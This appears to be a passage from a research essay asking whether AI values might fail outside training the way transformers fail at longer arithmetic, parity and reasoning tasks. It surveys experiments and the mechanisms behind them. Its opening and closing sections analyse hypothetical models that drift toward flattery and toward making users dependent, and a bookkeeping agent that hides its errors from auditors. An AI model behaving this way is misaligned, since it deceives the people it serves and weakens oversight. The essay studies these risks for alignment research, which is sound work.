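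Suppose the people rating the model's answers had a slight weakness for flattery, and the model came to value both being nice and making people depend on it. It might notice the second desire, but it would have to decide what to do about it using the desires it already has. It could drop either desire or merge the two into something new, and a bad choice would not cause a practical failure such as a collapsed bridge. On this argument, people show the same contrast. They try to calm the adrenaline rush that evolution gave them when it hurts them in a math test, but they feel no urge to stop using condoms, even though condoms prevent the reproduction that evolution selected for.

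Like Soares, the author expects training to teach general ability more readily than good values. Developers who meant to train a model on weather records but gave it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still end up with a more knowledgeable model, whereas training for good values has no such margin for error.

This affects what we can conclude from a failed sum. A transformer in a length experiment writes down its answer and stops, without any feedback that the answer is wrong. A bookkeeping agent that made the same mistake could notice that its ledger didn't balance and use a calculator. But checking the ledger would not reveal a preference for hiding errors. On this view, collapses of skill should matter less as systems act for longer and get more feedback, while a flaw in their values would remain. However, the author says self-correction works only if the system can still think clearly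 enough to see what is wrong, and it might not be able to if a skill collapses to near zero.

Values also get some outside feedback. Customers complain and auditors investigate, though only about what they can see. A system might also want to have the values its developers intended. The author accepts this possibility but points out that developers would first have to instill that wish firmly enough to outweigh its other wishes. The hopeful argument helps somewhat here, because a model that has learned a good concept of honesty from human writing, and whose character cares about being honest, could check its own habits against that concept, much as it checks a calculation against the bridge. The post gives examples but no experiments, so how often this would happen is an open question.

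### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two sides

In early 2025, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute between Soares's side and the optimists, Millidge and Pope, and thought each side was partly right. In the optimists' favor, he argued that people can have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that had taken on such preferences could apply them to things well beyond its current abilities.

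Byrnes is concerned with whether those preferences would survive a particular kind of learning, in which people produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on them without any new data from outside. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics because they can learn this way. Byrnes argues that Pope's account of human culture concentrates on producing and passing on ideas and neglects selecting and building on them. An AI system that could do all of this in any field would keep finding new options and new ways of seeing things, which would keep moving it away from the situations in which it trained.

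Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes and gave them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar. She returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Her designs worked well in the world where she tested them, but the humans then changed that world. Byrnes prefers this story to the usual evolution analogy, and has also come to think that evolution is too different from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it.

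Both sides can then be right about different conditions. A robust motivation to be helpful can guide an AI in a wide variety of situations, but it may not stay robust while the system keeps rethinking the world. Byrnes thought it could not be counted on to stay robust by default, but was not doomed to fail either. The AI models of the time could not settle the question, in Byrnes's view, because they did not yet learn in this open-ended way to any significant degree. One reader suggested that much depends on what a system's goals refer to. On this view, goals expressed in concepts should hold up in more new situations than goals tied to simple sensations such as sweetness, which would favor AI systems that learn their aims from language.

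### Where the three views part

The case for a collapse, the hopeful argument and the self-correction argument lead to different expectations on seven points:

1. **How sharply accuracy falls.** The precedent is most worrying if models really do fail within a few digits of the training length. A slow decline would fit better with the hopeful idea that small errors have small costs.
2. **What causes the fall.** A cause peculiar to arithmetic, such as losing track of digit positions, would tell us little about honesty. A general tendency to learn shortcuts would tell us more.
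3. **Whether the fixes last.** If broader training removes the limit, the hopeful argument gains support. If it only moves the limit further out, values may have a limit too. The self-correction argument implies that a fix for skills need not help with values.
4. **Whether developers can foresee the breaking point.** The case for a collapse assumes that they cannot. Millidge's advice to treat uncertain outcomes as bad requires a system that can tell when it is uncertain. On the self-correction argument there may be no breaking point to find, only a mismatch that is already present.
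5. **Whether large pretrained models still collapse.** These models have the broad knowledge on which the hopeful argument relies, so continued collapses would weaken it. The self-correction argument predicts that they should recover when they can check their work.
6. **How value behavior changes with distance from training.** It could stay good and then collapse, hold up or weaken slowly, or go wrong in small ways from the start that matter more as a system gains new options.
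7. **Whether competence survives.** Soares and the author of the Goodfire post both expect a system with the wrong values to remain capable, unlike a model that fails at 41 digits. On the persona selection model, the Assistant could turn into a different character with its skills intact, or the language model could simply simulate it badly.

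## How accuracy falls past the training length or depth

One of the earliest experiments to find a sudden collapse used the SCAN commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on all 16,990 commands that require at most 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which require 24 to 48. One test command, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", requires 25 actions, and both halves appear in training commands. The best network got 20.8% of the long commands right, compared with 99.8% when the commands were split randomly between training and test.

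The network that Lake and Baroni studied most closely averaged 13.8% accuracy. Nearly all its successes were on the shortest test commands, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Part of the problem was that the networks stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced their best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its accuracy then fell from 95.8% at 24 actions to 22.8% at 48, so a fault in stopping can make a more gradual decline look like a collapse.

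The test also combines greater length with new patterns. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the long commands contain a pattern such as "jump around left thrice", which never occurs in the training data because it takes 24 actions by itself. Other designs did no better. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports accuracy near 0% for convolutional networks on the same split.

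### Sums with a few more digits

Addition is a cleaner test, because adding longer numbers requires no new pattern. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a family of pretrained language models. They labeled each digit with its place, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". After training on numbers of up to 60 digits, the models correctly answered at least 99.8% of new sums in that range. But after training on numbers of at most 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero on 20-digit numbers.

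Training on a wider range of lengths changed the results. The table shows accuracy on 60-digit sums for models trained on up to 50 digits, which wrote the answer starting from either the highest digit or the units digit.

| Parameters | Highest digit first | Units first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

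The largest model lost almost no accuracy with ten extra digits. But larger models didn't always do better, and choosing a different random set of training data could change scores by 20 to 40 percentage points. After training on up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model scored between 20% and 50% at 60 digits, depending on when during training the researchers tested it. Doubling the length in that experiment therefore reduced accuracy less than going from 15 to 20 digits did in the other experiment.

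*Position Coupling* (2024) describes a similar pattern in the addition experiments by Zhou and colleagues. In the best runs, models trained on up to 10 digits were reliable only up to 10, those trained on up to 20 were reliable up to 25, and those trained on up to 30 were reliable up to 45. The ratio of reliable length to training length therefore rose from 1 to 1.5, and it reached 2.5 for models trained on up to 40 digits.

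*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) cites the failure at 20 digits as evidence that a model's size and the amount of training data often don't decide whether it can handle longer inputs. The 30-digit experiment supports the claim about data, because 10 million training examples gave about the same range of scores as 100,000. But the largest model succeeded at 60 digits, which suggests that size sometimes helps.

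Nogueira and colleagues don't report scores between 15 and 20 digits for the models that failed, so accuracy could have fallen over a span of several digits. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tested models just one digit past their training length. A small transformer trained on sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers, and one trained on ten-digit binary numbers failed at eleven.

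### Parity, multiplication and puzzles

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether much larger models would do better. The researchers fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and answers whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Training used strings of 10 to 21 bits, and the tests went up to 40. In a second task, the model worked out the final value of a variable in a short program. Training used programs of length 3 to 8, and the tests went up to 19. Accuracy on the programs was near perfect inside the training range and fell rapidly outside it. Model size made little difference on either task.

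Accuracy fell especially sharply in one variant of the parity test. Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% in that range and, on average, no better than guessing outside it. All the strings were the same length, so the drop came from the change in the number of 1s.

Similarly, a transformer did well on programs with more lines than it had seen in training, as long as the longest chain of dependent lines was no longer than in training. In the bookkeeping example, developers could test longer and longer tasks and still miss the kind of length that matters, such as the number of earlier decisions a report depends on.

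Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, on three harder tasks:

- **Multiplication.** The training set had about 1.8 million examples, none larger than two three-digit numbers or a four-digit and a two-digit number.
- **Choosing from a list.** The model had to pick the numbers with the highest total without taking two neighbors. Training covered lists of up to five numbers, and the tests used six to ten.
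- **Logic puzzles.** The model had to work out from clues who lives in which house and what they own. Training covered up to four houses with four attributes each.

In all three tasks, accuracy was high inside the training range and dropped sharply outside it. When trained to write out every intermediate step, the model scored near-perfectly on familiar sizes but failed completely on problems that needed wider or deeper calculations. Dziri and colleagues also kept training on multiplication long after accuracy on familiar sizes had leveled off, in one run that cost $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

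### Whether the scoring creates the drop

Exact-match scoring might make these drops look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that it has this effect on emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. In their account, the accuracy of each token improves smoothly with size, and the jump comes from requiring every token to be right. Their argument is about model size rather than input length, but the same arithmetic applies to length.

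If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy on n digits is

pⁿ

With p = 0.99, the model gets 82% of 20-digit answers right but only 37% of 100-digit answers. With p = 0.95, the figures are 36% and under 1%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the GPT-3 family, where accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition fell approximately geometrically as the answers grew from one digit to five. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of appearing to jump. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

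However, the formula can't explain the failure at 20 digits. Suppose a model gets 99% of 15-digit answers right. If errors are independent, its accuracy per digit is 0.99 to the power 1/15, or about 99.93%. At the same accuracy per digit, the model would get 98.7% of 20-digit answers right. To score below 1%, its accuracy per digit would have to fall below 80%, about a 300-fold rise in the error rate per digit over five extra digits.

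Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the errors aren't really independent, but a weaker conclusion holds without that assumption. If 99% of the 15-digit answers are completely right, at least 99% of their digits are right. If every 20-digit answer is wrong, each has at least one wrong digit, so at most 95% of their digits are right. Accuracy per digit must therefore have fallen, though possibly by only a few points.

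Accuracy on SCAN also fell faster than it would have if errors were independent and equally common at every length. With the correct number of actions supplied, the best network scored 95.8% at 24 actions. Under that assumption, doubling the length would have squared the score, giving 92% at 48 actions, but the network scored 22.8%.

### What partial credit measures

A model can fail suddenly even when its accuracy under partial credit falls gradually. The model that adds only the last 40 digits gets every total wrong past 40 digits, but it still gets about 98% of the digits right at 41 digits, 67% at 60, and 40% at 100, ignoring a possible final carry.

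Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues have raised related problems with partial-credit scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2,724 to a sum whose answer is 9,724. Only one digit is wrong, but the total is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in a word-unscrambling test, the partial-credit score barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact matches. Partial credit also rewards models for getting the last digit of a product right, which Dziri and colleagues found they often do without doing the multiplication, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

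Sudden jumps can also remain when the scoring method changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) tried several partial-credit scores on three text-generation tasks and found a jump with every score. Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes that suddenness as contested.

For length, Anil and colleagues' parity test gets around much of the problem because the answer is a single symbol. A longer input doesn't mean more symbols to get right. Small slips while counting don't explain the result either. If a model slips on each 1 with probability ε, and two slips cancel out, its accuracy on a string with n ones is

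(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ) / 2

A model with 99.9% accuracy at 20 ones would still have about 99.8% at 30. The actual models dropped to chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second argument does apply to single-symbol answers. If the probability that a model gives to the right answer falls from 51% to 49%, a score that counts only its top choice jumps from right to wrong. But outside the training range, the parity models tended to give one answer when the string had many more 1s than 0s, and the other when it had many more 0s. So even if their confidence changed smoothly, they were no longer computing parity, and were right at some counts and wrong at others by coincidence.

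### Where the errors fall

In the few of these papers that report accuracy digit by digit or step by step, errors usually come in clusters. Nogueira and colleagues show a 60-digit sum by a model trained on 30 digits. The model labels the first 23 places correctly, skips the next ten, and labels the rest correctly. They saw such skipping across model sizes and training ranges. If every other digit in that answer was right, the model wrote 51 of 61 digits correctly. Under the formula pⁿ, the ten missing digits would count as ten independent errors, but a single fault removed them all.

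Xu and colleagues trained models only on sums in which at least one number had n digits, then tested them on other lengths, including shorter ones. Errors were concentrated in columns n and n + 1 of the answer, because in training the models had never seen a sum with nothing to add in column n. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* trained a model on only one-digit and three-digit numbers. When given four-digit numbers, the model dropped a digit at random and treated them as three-digit numbers.

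Anil and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on error rates. They had models write out the running parity after each bit, so every step could be checked. When the string was longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, at positions that training had covered. The error rate per step had risen abruptly, so the collapse was not just rare errors adding up over more steps. A larger model with a few worked examples in its prompt, however, had a roughly constant error rate from step to step, which produces the gradual decline that the scoring argument predicts.

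Dziri and colleagues checked whole calculations. Nearly all the early steps were right, but deeper in the calculation, the share of steps that were right and depended only on right steps fell sharply toward zero. Most of the wrong steps carried forward an earlier mistake. Among correct final answers to multiplication problems of one unfamiliar size, 82.3% came with at least one error in the written steps.

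They also derived a limit on accuracy over repeated steps. Let sₙ be the chance of being right after n steps, ε the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and c the highest chance that a wrong one becomes right again by luck. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers calculations that stay right, and the second covers lucky recoveries. If the bound holds exactly, accuracy declines geometrically toward c / (c + ε). For example, with a 5% chance of going wrong and a 1% chance of recovering, accuracy levels off at about 17%.

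But because ε is constant, accuracy declines at the same rate from the first step, with no change at the edge of the training range. A constant ε can describe how a model loses accuracy on longer calculations, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 did well on familiar sizes and failed just beyond them.

### Two experiments on depth from 2026

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that combine several historical dates, such as which of four events happened between the end of World War I and the moon landing. They counted only questions for which the model reliably knew every date, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to combine facts it knew. They call this failure "composition collapse", and it varied widely between models that knew the facts about equally well. Despite the title, their main finding is not a sudden fall in accuracy with depth.

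They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, with rewards for correct answers to questions at chosen depths. A question's depth is roughly the number of facts the model must combine to answer it. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Training depths | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 88.0% | 30.2% | 21.1% | 18.9% |
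| 2 and 4 | 95.8% | 75.5% | 40.5% | 25.8% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 47.6% | 23.1% |
| 2, 4 and 6, heavier training | 100% | 91.5% | 72.1% | 28.1% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, heavier training | 100% | 92.2% | 79.4% | 64.0% |

Training at depths 2 and 4 improved accuracy by about 45 percentage points at depth 4. The improvement fell to about 20 points at depth 6, the first untrained depth tested, and to about 7 points at depth 8.

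The last two rows come closer to a sudden drop just past the training depth. Without depth 8 in the training data, accuracy fell from 72.1% at depth 6 to 28.1% at depth 8. With depth 8 included, it fell only from 79.4% to 64.0%. Deeper questions are harder anyway, but most of the difference at depth 8 came from whether the model had trained at that depth. Even so, 28.1% is well above zero, and above the 18.9% the model scored before the extra training.

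These figures are rough because few questions at depth 8 passed the check on known facts. Yu and colleagues also grouped some questions with seven facts under depth 4, nine under depth 6 and eleven under depth 8, which could make a sharp drop look gradual. They reviewed 251 failures from several models and attributed 70 to scoring or formatting, although the reasoning in those cases was largely correct. Failure rates also varied by question type. At depth 4, another model, Qwen3-8B, failed 93% of the questions that required putting all the events in order, but only 38% of those that asked which events came after a given one. Each of these two percentages is based on fewer than 15 questions.

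Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that move between them. In one kind of world, the order of two actions makes no difference, just as walking forward then right leads to the same place as walking right then forward. A transformer saw most of the moves in training, and the hidden ones followed from those moves and this rule. A hidden move has depth 1 if it follows directly from moves seen in training. It has depth 2 if working it out requires first working out a depth-1 move, and so on.

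The model recovered 95% of hidden moves at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. From depth 5 on, it did no better than guessing. Detkov and Thomson describe this as an approximately geometric decline, with accuracy at each depth about 0.4 times that at the previous depth. From depth 1 to depth 4, the successive ratios are about 0.52, 0.31 and 0.33.

All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain this decline, because every answer is a single state. A constant 5% failure rate at each depth can't explain it either, because accuracy would then be 95%, 90%, 86% and 81%. A conclusion in this world can depend on up to three earlier moves. Even if the model had to infer all three, and got each inference right 95% of the time, accuracy at depth 2 would still be 81%. The observed 49% means that deeper inferences became much less reliable in themselves, or that their errors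 were strongly connected.

The shape of the decline also depended on training. The model in the main result was trained to combine two moves at a time. Models trained to combine three or four were more accurate at greater depths, and their accuracy leveled off at roughly 10% and 20%, respectively, instead of falling to chance.

### Which results are collapses

The table sorts the main results by the shape of the accuracy curve. Where a paper tested only one point beyond the training range, the shape is partly a guess.

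| Experiment | Training range | Result beyond it | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni, commands | Up to 22 actions | 20.8% at best over 24 to 48 actions | Collapse, less abrupt with the length supplied |
| Nogueira and colleagues, sums | Up to 15 digits | 0% at 20 digits | Collapse |
| Nogueira and colleagues, largest model | Up to 50 digits | 98.8% at 60 digits | Almost no fall yet |
| Anil and colleagues, parity | 10 to 20 ones | Chance on average | Collapse |
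| Dziri and colleagues, with written steps | Small problems | Complete failure on wider or deeper ones | Collapse |
| Yu and colleagues, historical dates | Depths 2 and 4 | 40.5% at depth 6, 25.8% at depth 8 | Gradual decay |
| Detkov and Thomson, hidden moves | Visible moves only | 95%, 49%, 15% and 5% at depths 1 to 4 | Steep geometric decay |

The collapses on sums and parity, at least, are real and don't result from the choice of score. But they come from models trained on one narrow task. The 2026 depth experiments look more like gradual decay, although that label depends partly on the scale. A fall from 95% to 5% over four levels of depth would count as a collapse on a graph that ran to depth 100.

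Averaging across models can also make sudden collapses look gradual. If ten models like those of Zhou and colleagues each collapsed suddenly at a different length between 41 and 100 digits, their average accuracy would decline steadily. A company that deploys one AI system needs to know that system's own accuracy curve.

If value behavior decayed like accuracy on the hidden moves, the bookkeeping system would start to conceal some errors soon after its work moved beyond the tested cases, while still reporting others. Auditors could notice the trend before honest reports became rare. If value behavior instead collapsed as accuracy did on parity, auditors would have no such warning.

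## What causes the collapse

The cause of the collapse in parity accuracy partly determines whether value behavior could collapse the same way. Researchers have traced failures on long inputs to at least five mechanisms, several of which can act at once in the same model. Some would be expected to cause a sudden failure at the edge of the training range, others a slow decline.

### Positions the model never trained on

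With a learned absolute encoding, training adjusts a position's vector only when a sequence is long enough to reach that position. If the longest training sequence has 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 keeps its random starting values, or shrinks toward zero if training uses weight decay. In a longer sequence, the attention scores at the new positions depend on vectors that contain no information about the task.

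*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) isolated this effect in a model with one layer and one attention head. The model was trained to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of a sequence, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, and was tested on sequences of up to 48. With a learned absolute encoding, accuracy was 100% inside the training range and about 7% beyond it, where guessing would give 5%. The head had learned to attend to a fixed position inside the training range, so it attended to the wrong token in longer sequences. Stretching or rescaling the trained vectors afterward did not help.

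With a rotary encoding, the same model's accuracy declined slowly, to 83% at 48 tokens. Its attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens, so a rule such as "look one place back" carries over to any length. But in this task the distance never changes. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, changed the distance while keeping the length fixed at 256 tokens. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested other delays. The models had seen every position in training, yet accuracy fell outside the trained delays, and it fell most with the rotary encoding. Models with no positional encoding did best, unless they were very small. A 41-digit sum combines both problems, because it adds new positions and puts matching digits further apart than in training.

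Even a position that has a well-defined encoding can be hard to find. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models that had to return the token at a given position averaged 60% accuracy at ten times the training length. The paper traces this to two errors in the attention scores, one proportional to the position and one to its square. The second error is a hundred times larger at position 100 than at 10. Finding tokens by their content works much better. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy at up to 53 times the original length on a task that models could solve this way, and almost no generalization on a similar task that required finding tokens by position.

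### Shortcuts that match the algorithm only inside the range

Some shortcuts fail only on certain inputs, unlike the rule that adds only the last 40 digits. With these shortcuts, how quickly accuracy falls depends on how common those inputs are.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model sees a graph, a set of points with links between some of them, and must say which pairs of points are connected by a path. The correct method follows links outward from each point. A shortcut that usually works on random graphs is to answer yes whenever both points have many links. Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points scored almost perfectly on new random graphs. They scored nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every point was linked to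 every other point in its group. These graphs also had 20 points, so the models failed even though the graphs were no larger than those in training.

Longer inputs can expose a shortcut because they more often contain cases that are rare in shorter ones. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 different numbers. All the models reached perfect accuracy at that length, but they had learned two different methods. One used only the first attention layer and could not sort runs of consecutive numbers, such as 51, 52, 53, even in short lists. The other used both attention layers and could sort these runs.

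Random lists of 16 rarely reveal the difference. If the numbers come from 1 to 128, neighbors in a sorted list of 16 are about 7.6 apart on average. In a list of 64 they are about 2 apart, and in a list of 128 every gap is 1. Accuracy therefore falls as closely spaced numbers become more common, though the model had the flaw all along.

The random starting weights decided which method a model learned. In one set of 100 runs, 26 learned the method that generalized. When Gatmiry and colleagues increased the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013, every run learned it. When they instead increased the first layer's scale to 0.012, none did. On the task of finding the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the models that relied on one attention layer generalized better. So the solution that keeps working can be either the simpler or the more complex one.

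### Attention spread thin

Attention can also fail without new positions or a shortcut. To turn scores into weights, a transformer uses a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights always add up to 1, so each extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the relevant token scores g higher than each of the n − 1 other tokens, which all have equal scores. Its weight is

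eᵍ / (eᵍ + n − 1)

For g = 5, eᵍ is about 148, so the relevant token has a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only 0.13 among 1,000.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot avoid this dilution. A finite vocabulary keeps all attention scores between fixed limits. If those limits differ by δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n, which approaches zero as n grows. A value of 5 for g is realistic. When two small Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, read about 4,000 tokens of code, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across attention heads. But some heads in the smaller model reached 14.8. With a difference that large, one token could keep half the weight against about 2.6 million others, so dilution affects some heads at much shorter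 lengths than others.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small attention model to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report its category. Li, Boduljak and Zhou repeated the task with a similar model in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025). The table compares their results with the weight the formula gives for g = 5.

| Items | Weight at g = 5 (calculated) | Accuracy, Veličković and colleagues | Accuracy, Li and colleagues |
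|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 0.54 | 89.7% | 96.8% |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 53.8% | 78.0% |
| 16,384 | 0.01 | 12.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy declined gradually, but the answer to a single question can still flip suddenly. Suppose all the other tokens point to the same wrong answer, and the model chooses the answer with the larger total weight. The model then answers correctly only while eᵍ is greater than n − 1. With g = 5, the right answer's weight falls from 0.501 at 149 tokens to 0.499 at 150, and the model switches to the wrong answer. Gatmiry and colleagues derive nearly the same condition for lists that contain many copies of the second-smallest number, and suggest that it explains why some models struggle with duplicates.

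If the other tokens were instead split evenly among ten wrong answers, the right one would keep winning up to about 1,500 tokens. Each question therefore flips at its own length, and averaging over many questions produces a smooth curve. A test of nearly identical questions would show a collapse.

Li and colleagues identified a further effect, which they call vanishing variance. When attention averages over more tokens, its output differs less from one input to the next, just as the average of a hundred dice rolls varies less than the average of three. The later parts of the network, which were trained on more varied outputs, then receive values bunched around the mean. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the spread of one output component fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n random tokens without positional encoding, so going from 16 to 1,024 tokens would reduce it about eightfold.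 The spread also fell for ordinary sentences, but these were within the lengths Llama was trained on, so the shrinkage alone doesn't show that the model gets long texts wrong. Li and colleagues measured the losses of accuracy in their own small models.

In some tasks, dilution shrinks the right answer's lead over wrong ones but never eliminates it. *Learning What's Missing* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that must name a token absent from its input, as a board-game player must find an empty square. Its theorem covers a one-layer model that attends equally to every token. If the model scores absent tokens above present ones by a margin C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a further balance condition, it keeps a margin of at least 2C/s at length s. With C = 10, the guaranteed margin at length 20 is 1, which makes each absent token at least e (about 2.7) times as likely as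 a present one, compared with about 22,000 times at the start. A model that always chose its top answer would stay right, but one that sampled tokens according to their probabilities would make more and more mistakes as the input grew.

Dilution is too gradual to be the main cause of a failure one digit past the training length. At g = 5, going from 40 to 41 tokens reduces the relevant token's weight only from 0.792 to 0.788. That could change an answer only if the model was already close to giving a different one.

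### A fixed number of layers

Some tasks need more steps as they get longer, but a transformer has the same number of layers for every input. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups many times. If a model follows the ball one swap at a time, it must work out each new location in a higher layer than the last, because information only moves upward while the network computes a token. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how the model eventually runs out of layers.

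A model can do better by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, so that each extra layer multiplies the number of swaps it can handle. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that the maximum number of reasoning steps L layers can complete in one pass is between 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2. For three layers that means three or four steps, and for ten layers between 511 and 9,841. But according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), no fixed number of layers can track a changing state or decide graph connectivity at every length, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough.

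Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity for paths of up to 3ᴸ links and no further. Their trained models were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 links apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, and unreliable beyond those distances. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025), accuracy on nested true-or-false expressions dropped rapidly toward 50%, the level of guessing, beyond a certain depth of nesting. The model worked out deeper parts of an expression in later layers, but longer expressions needed no extra layers if the nesting was no deeper. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) found that, on a harder state-tracking task, the longest sequence a transformer could handle with over 90% accuracy generally increased as the number of layers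 rose from one to eight.

This mechanism predicts a sudden failure at a point set by the number of layers, not by the longest training example. Ye and colleagues' two-layer transformers failed on chains with paths of at most nine links, which two layers should have been enough to handle. They failed because too many of the random graphs in the training data contained paths longer than nine links. The model could not solve those examples by following links, and they strengthened the shortcut of counting links. A model with enough layers can often go past its training length. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), transformers with the depth that theory requires mostly scored 100%, even on inputs up to twice as long as those in training.

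A model can take more steps than its number of layers would otherwise allow if it reuses the same layers in a loop or writes out intermediate steps. But *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that looped transformers still fail at extreme lengths, because errors accumulate in their intermediate results and the models rarely correct them.

### Learning to stop at the training length

A model that writes an answer must also determine when to end it. If no training answer is longer than 40 symbols, always stopping by the 40th causes no errors during training.

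Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of the letters a and b, to swap every a for a b and vice versa, or to reverse the string. Some models trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters and others on 21 to 30. As soon as strings exceeded the training limit, the error rate rose toward 100%. When copying and swapping, most failed answers contained no wrong letters but stopped too early. When reversing, the models made mistakes from the beginning of the answer.

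In another version of the experiment, they padded every answer with extra symbols to a total of 70. The models had therefore written symbols at all 70 positions in training and had no reason to end the output at 40, but they still stopped copying at about the training limit and switched to padding. This shows that the models had learned how long the meaningful part of an answer should be, and that neither unseen positions nor the end marker alone can explain the failure.

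*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* compared models that had learned to predict an end marker with models that had not. The models that had never learned to predict it could close brackets well at ten times the training length when forced to write answers of the correct length. The models that had learned to predict it did worse. Some of these had organized their internal states by position in the sequence, although the task didn't require it. Others got stuck in a cluster of similar states once the end marker became the most likely next symbol.

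### When more tokens matter

These mechanisms don't explain why length harms some tasks much more than others. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues argue in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) that a major factor is the number of earlier tokens each prediction depends on, which they call the sparsity, k. They prove that an idealized attention head generalizes to longer inputs under two main conditions: k must stay fixed and small compared with the training length, and the relevant tokens must stay within a limited distance of one another.

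Addition with the units written first meets the first condition but not the second, because matching digits move further apart as the numbers grow. This fits the earlier finding that models often add digits from the wrong column.

Golowich and colleagues tested the first condition with a version of parity that counted only certain marked bits. They trained models on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, using a technique that also exposed them to higher position numbers. Models trained with at most four, six or eight marked bits were almost perfect at up to 500 tokens, as long as the number of marked bits stayed within the training range. With more marked bits than that, accuracy fell rapidly, even on sequences of lengths seen in training, as it had on Anil and colleagues' 30-bit strings.

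In another test, models wrote out the running parity after every one, two, three or four bits. Writing it less often made the answer shorter but meant that each symbol depended on more input bits. On long strings, the models that wrote it after every bit did best, even though they had more symbols to get right.

### Could these mechanisms affect values?

None of these papers applies its mechanism to honesty or harm, so the comparison that follows is the author's inference.

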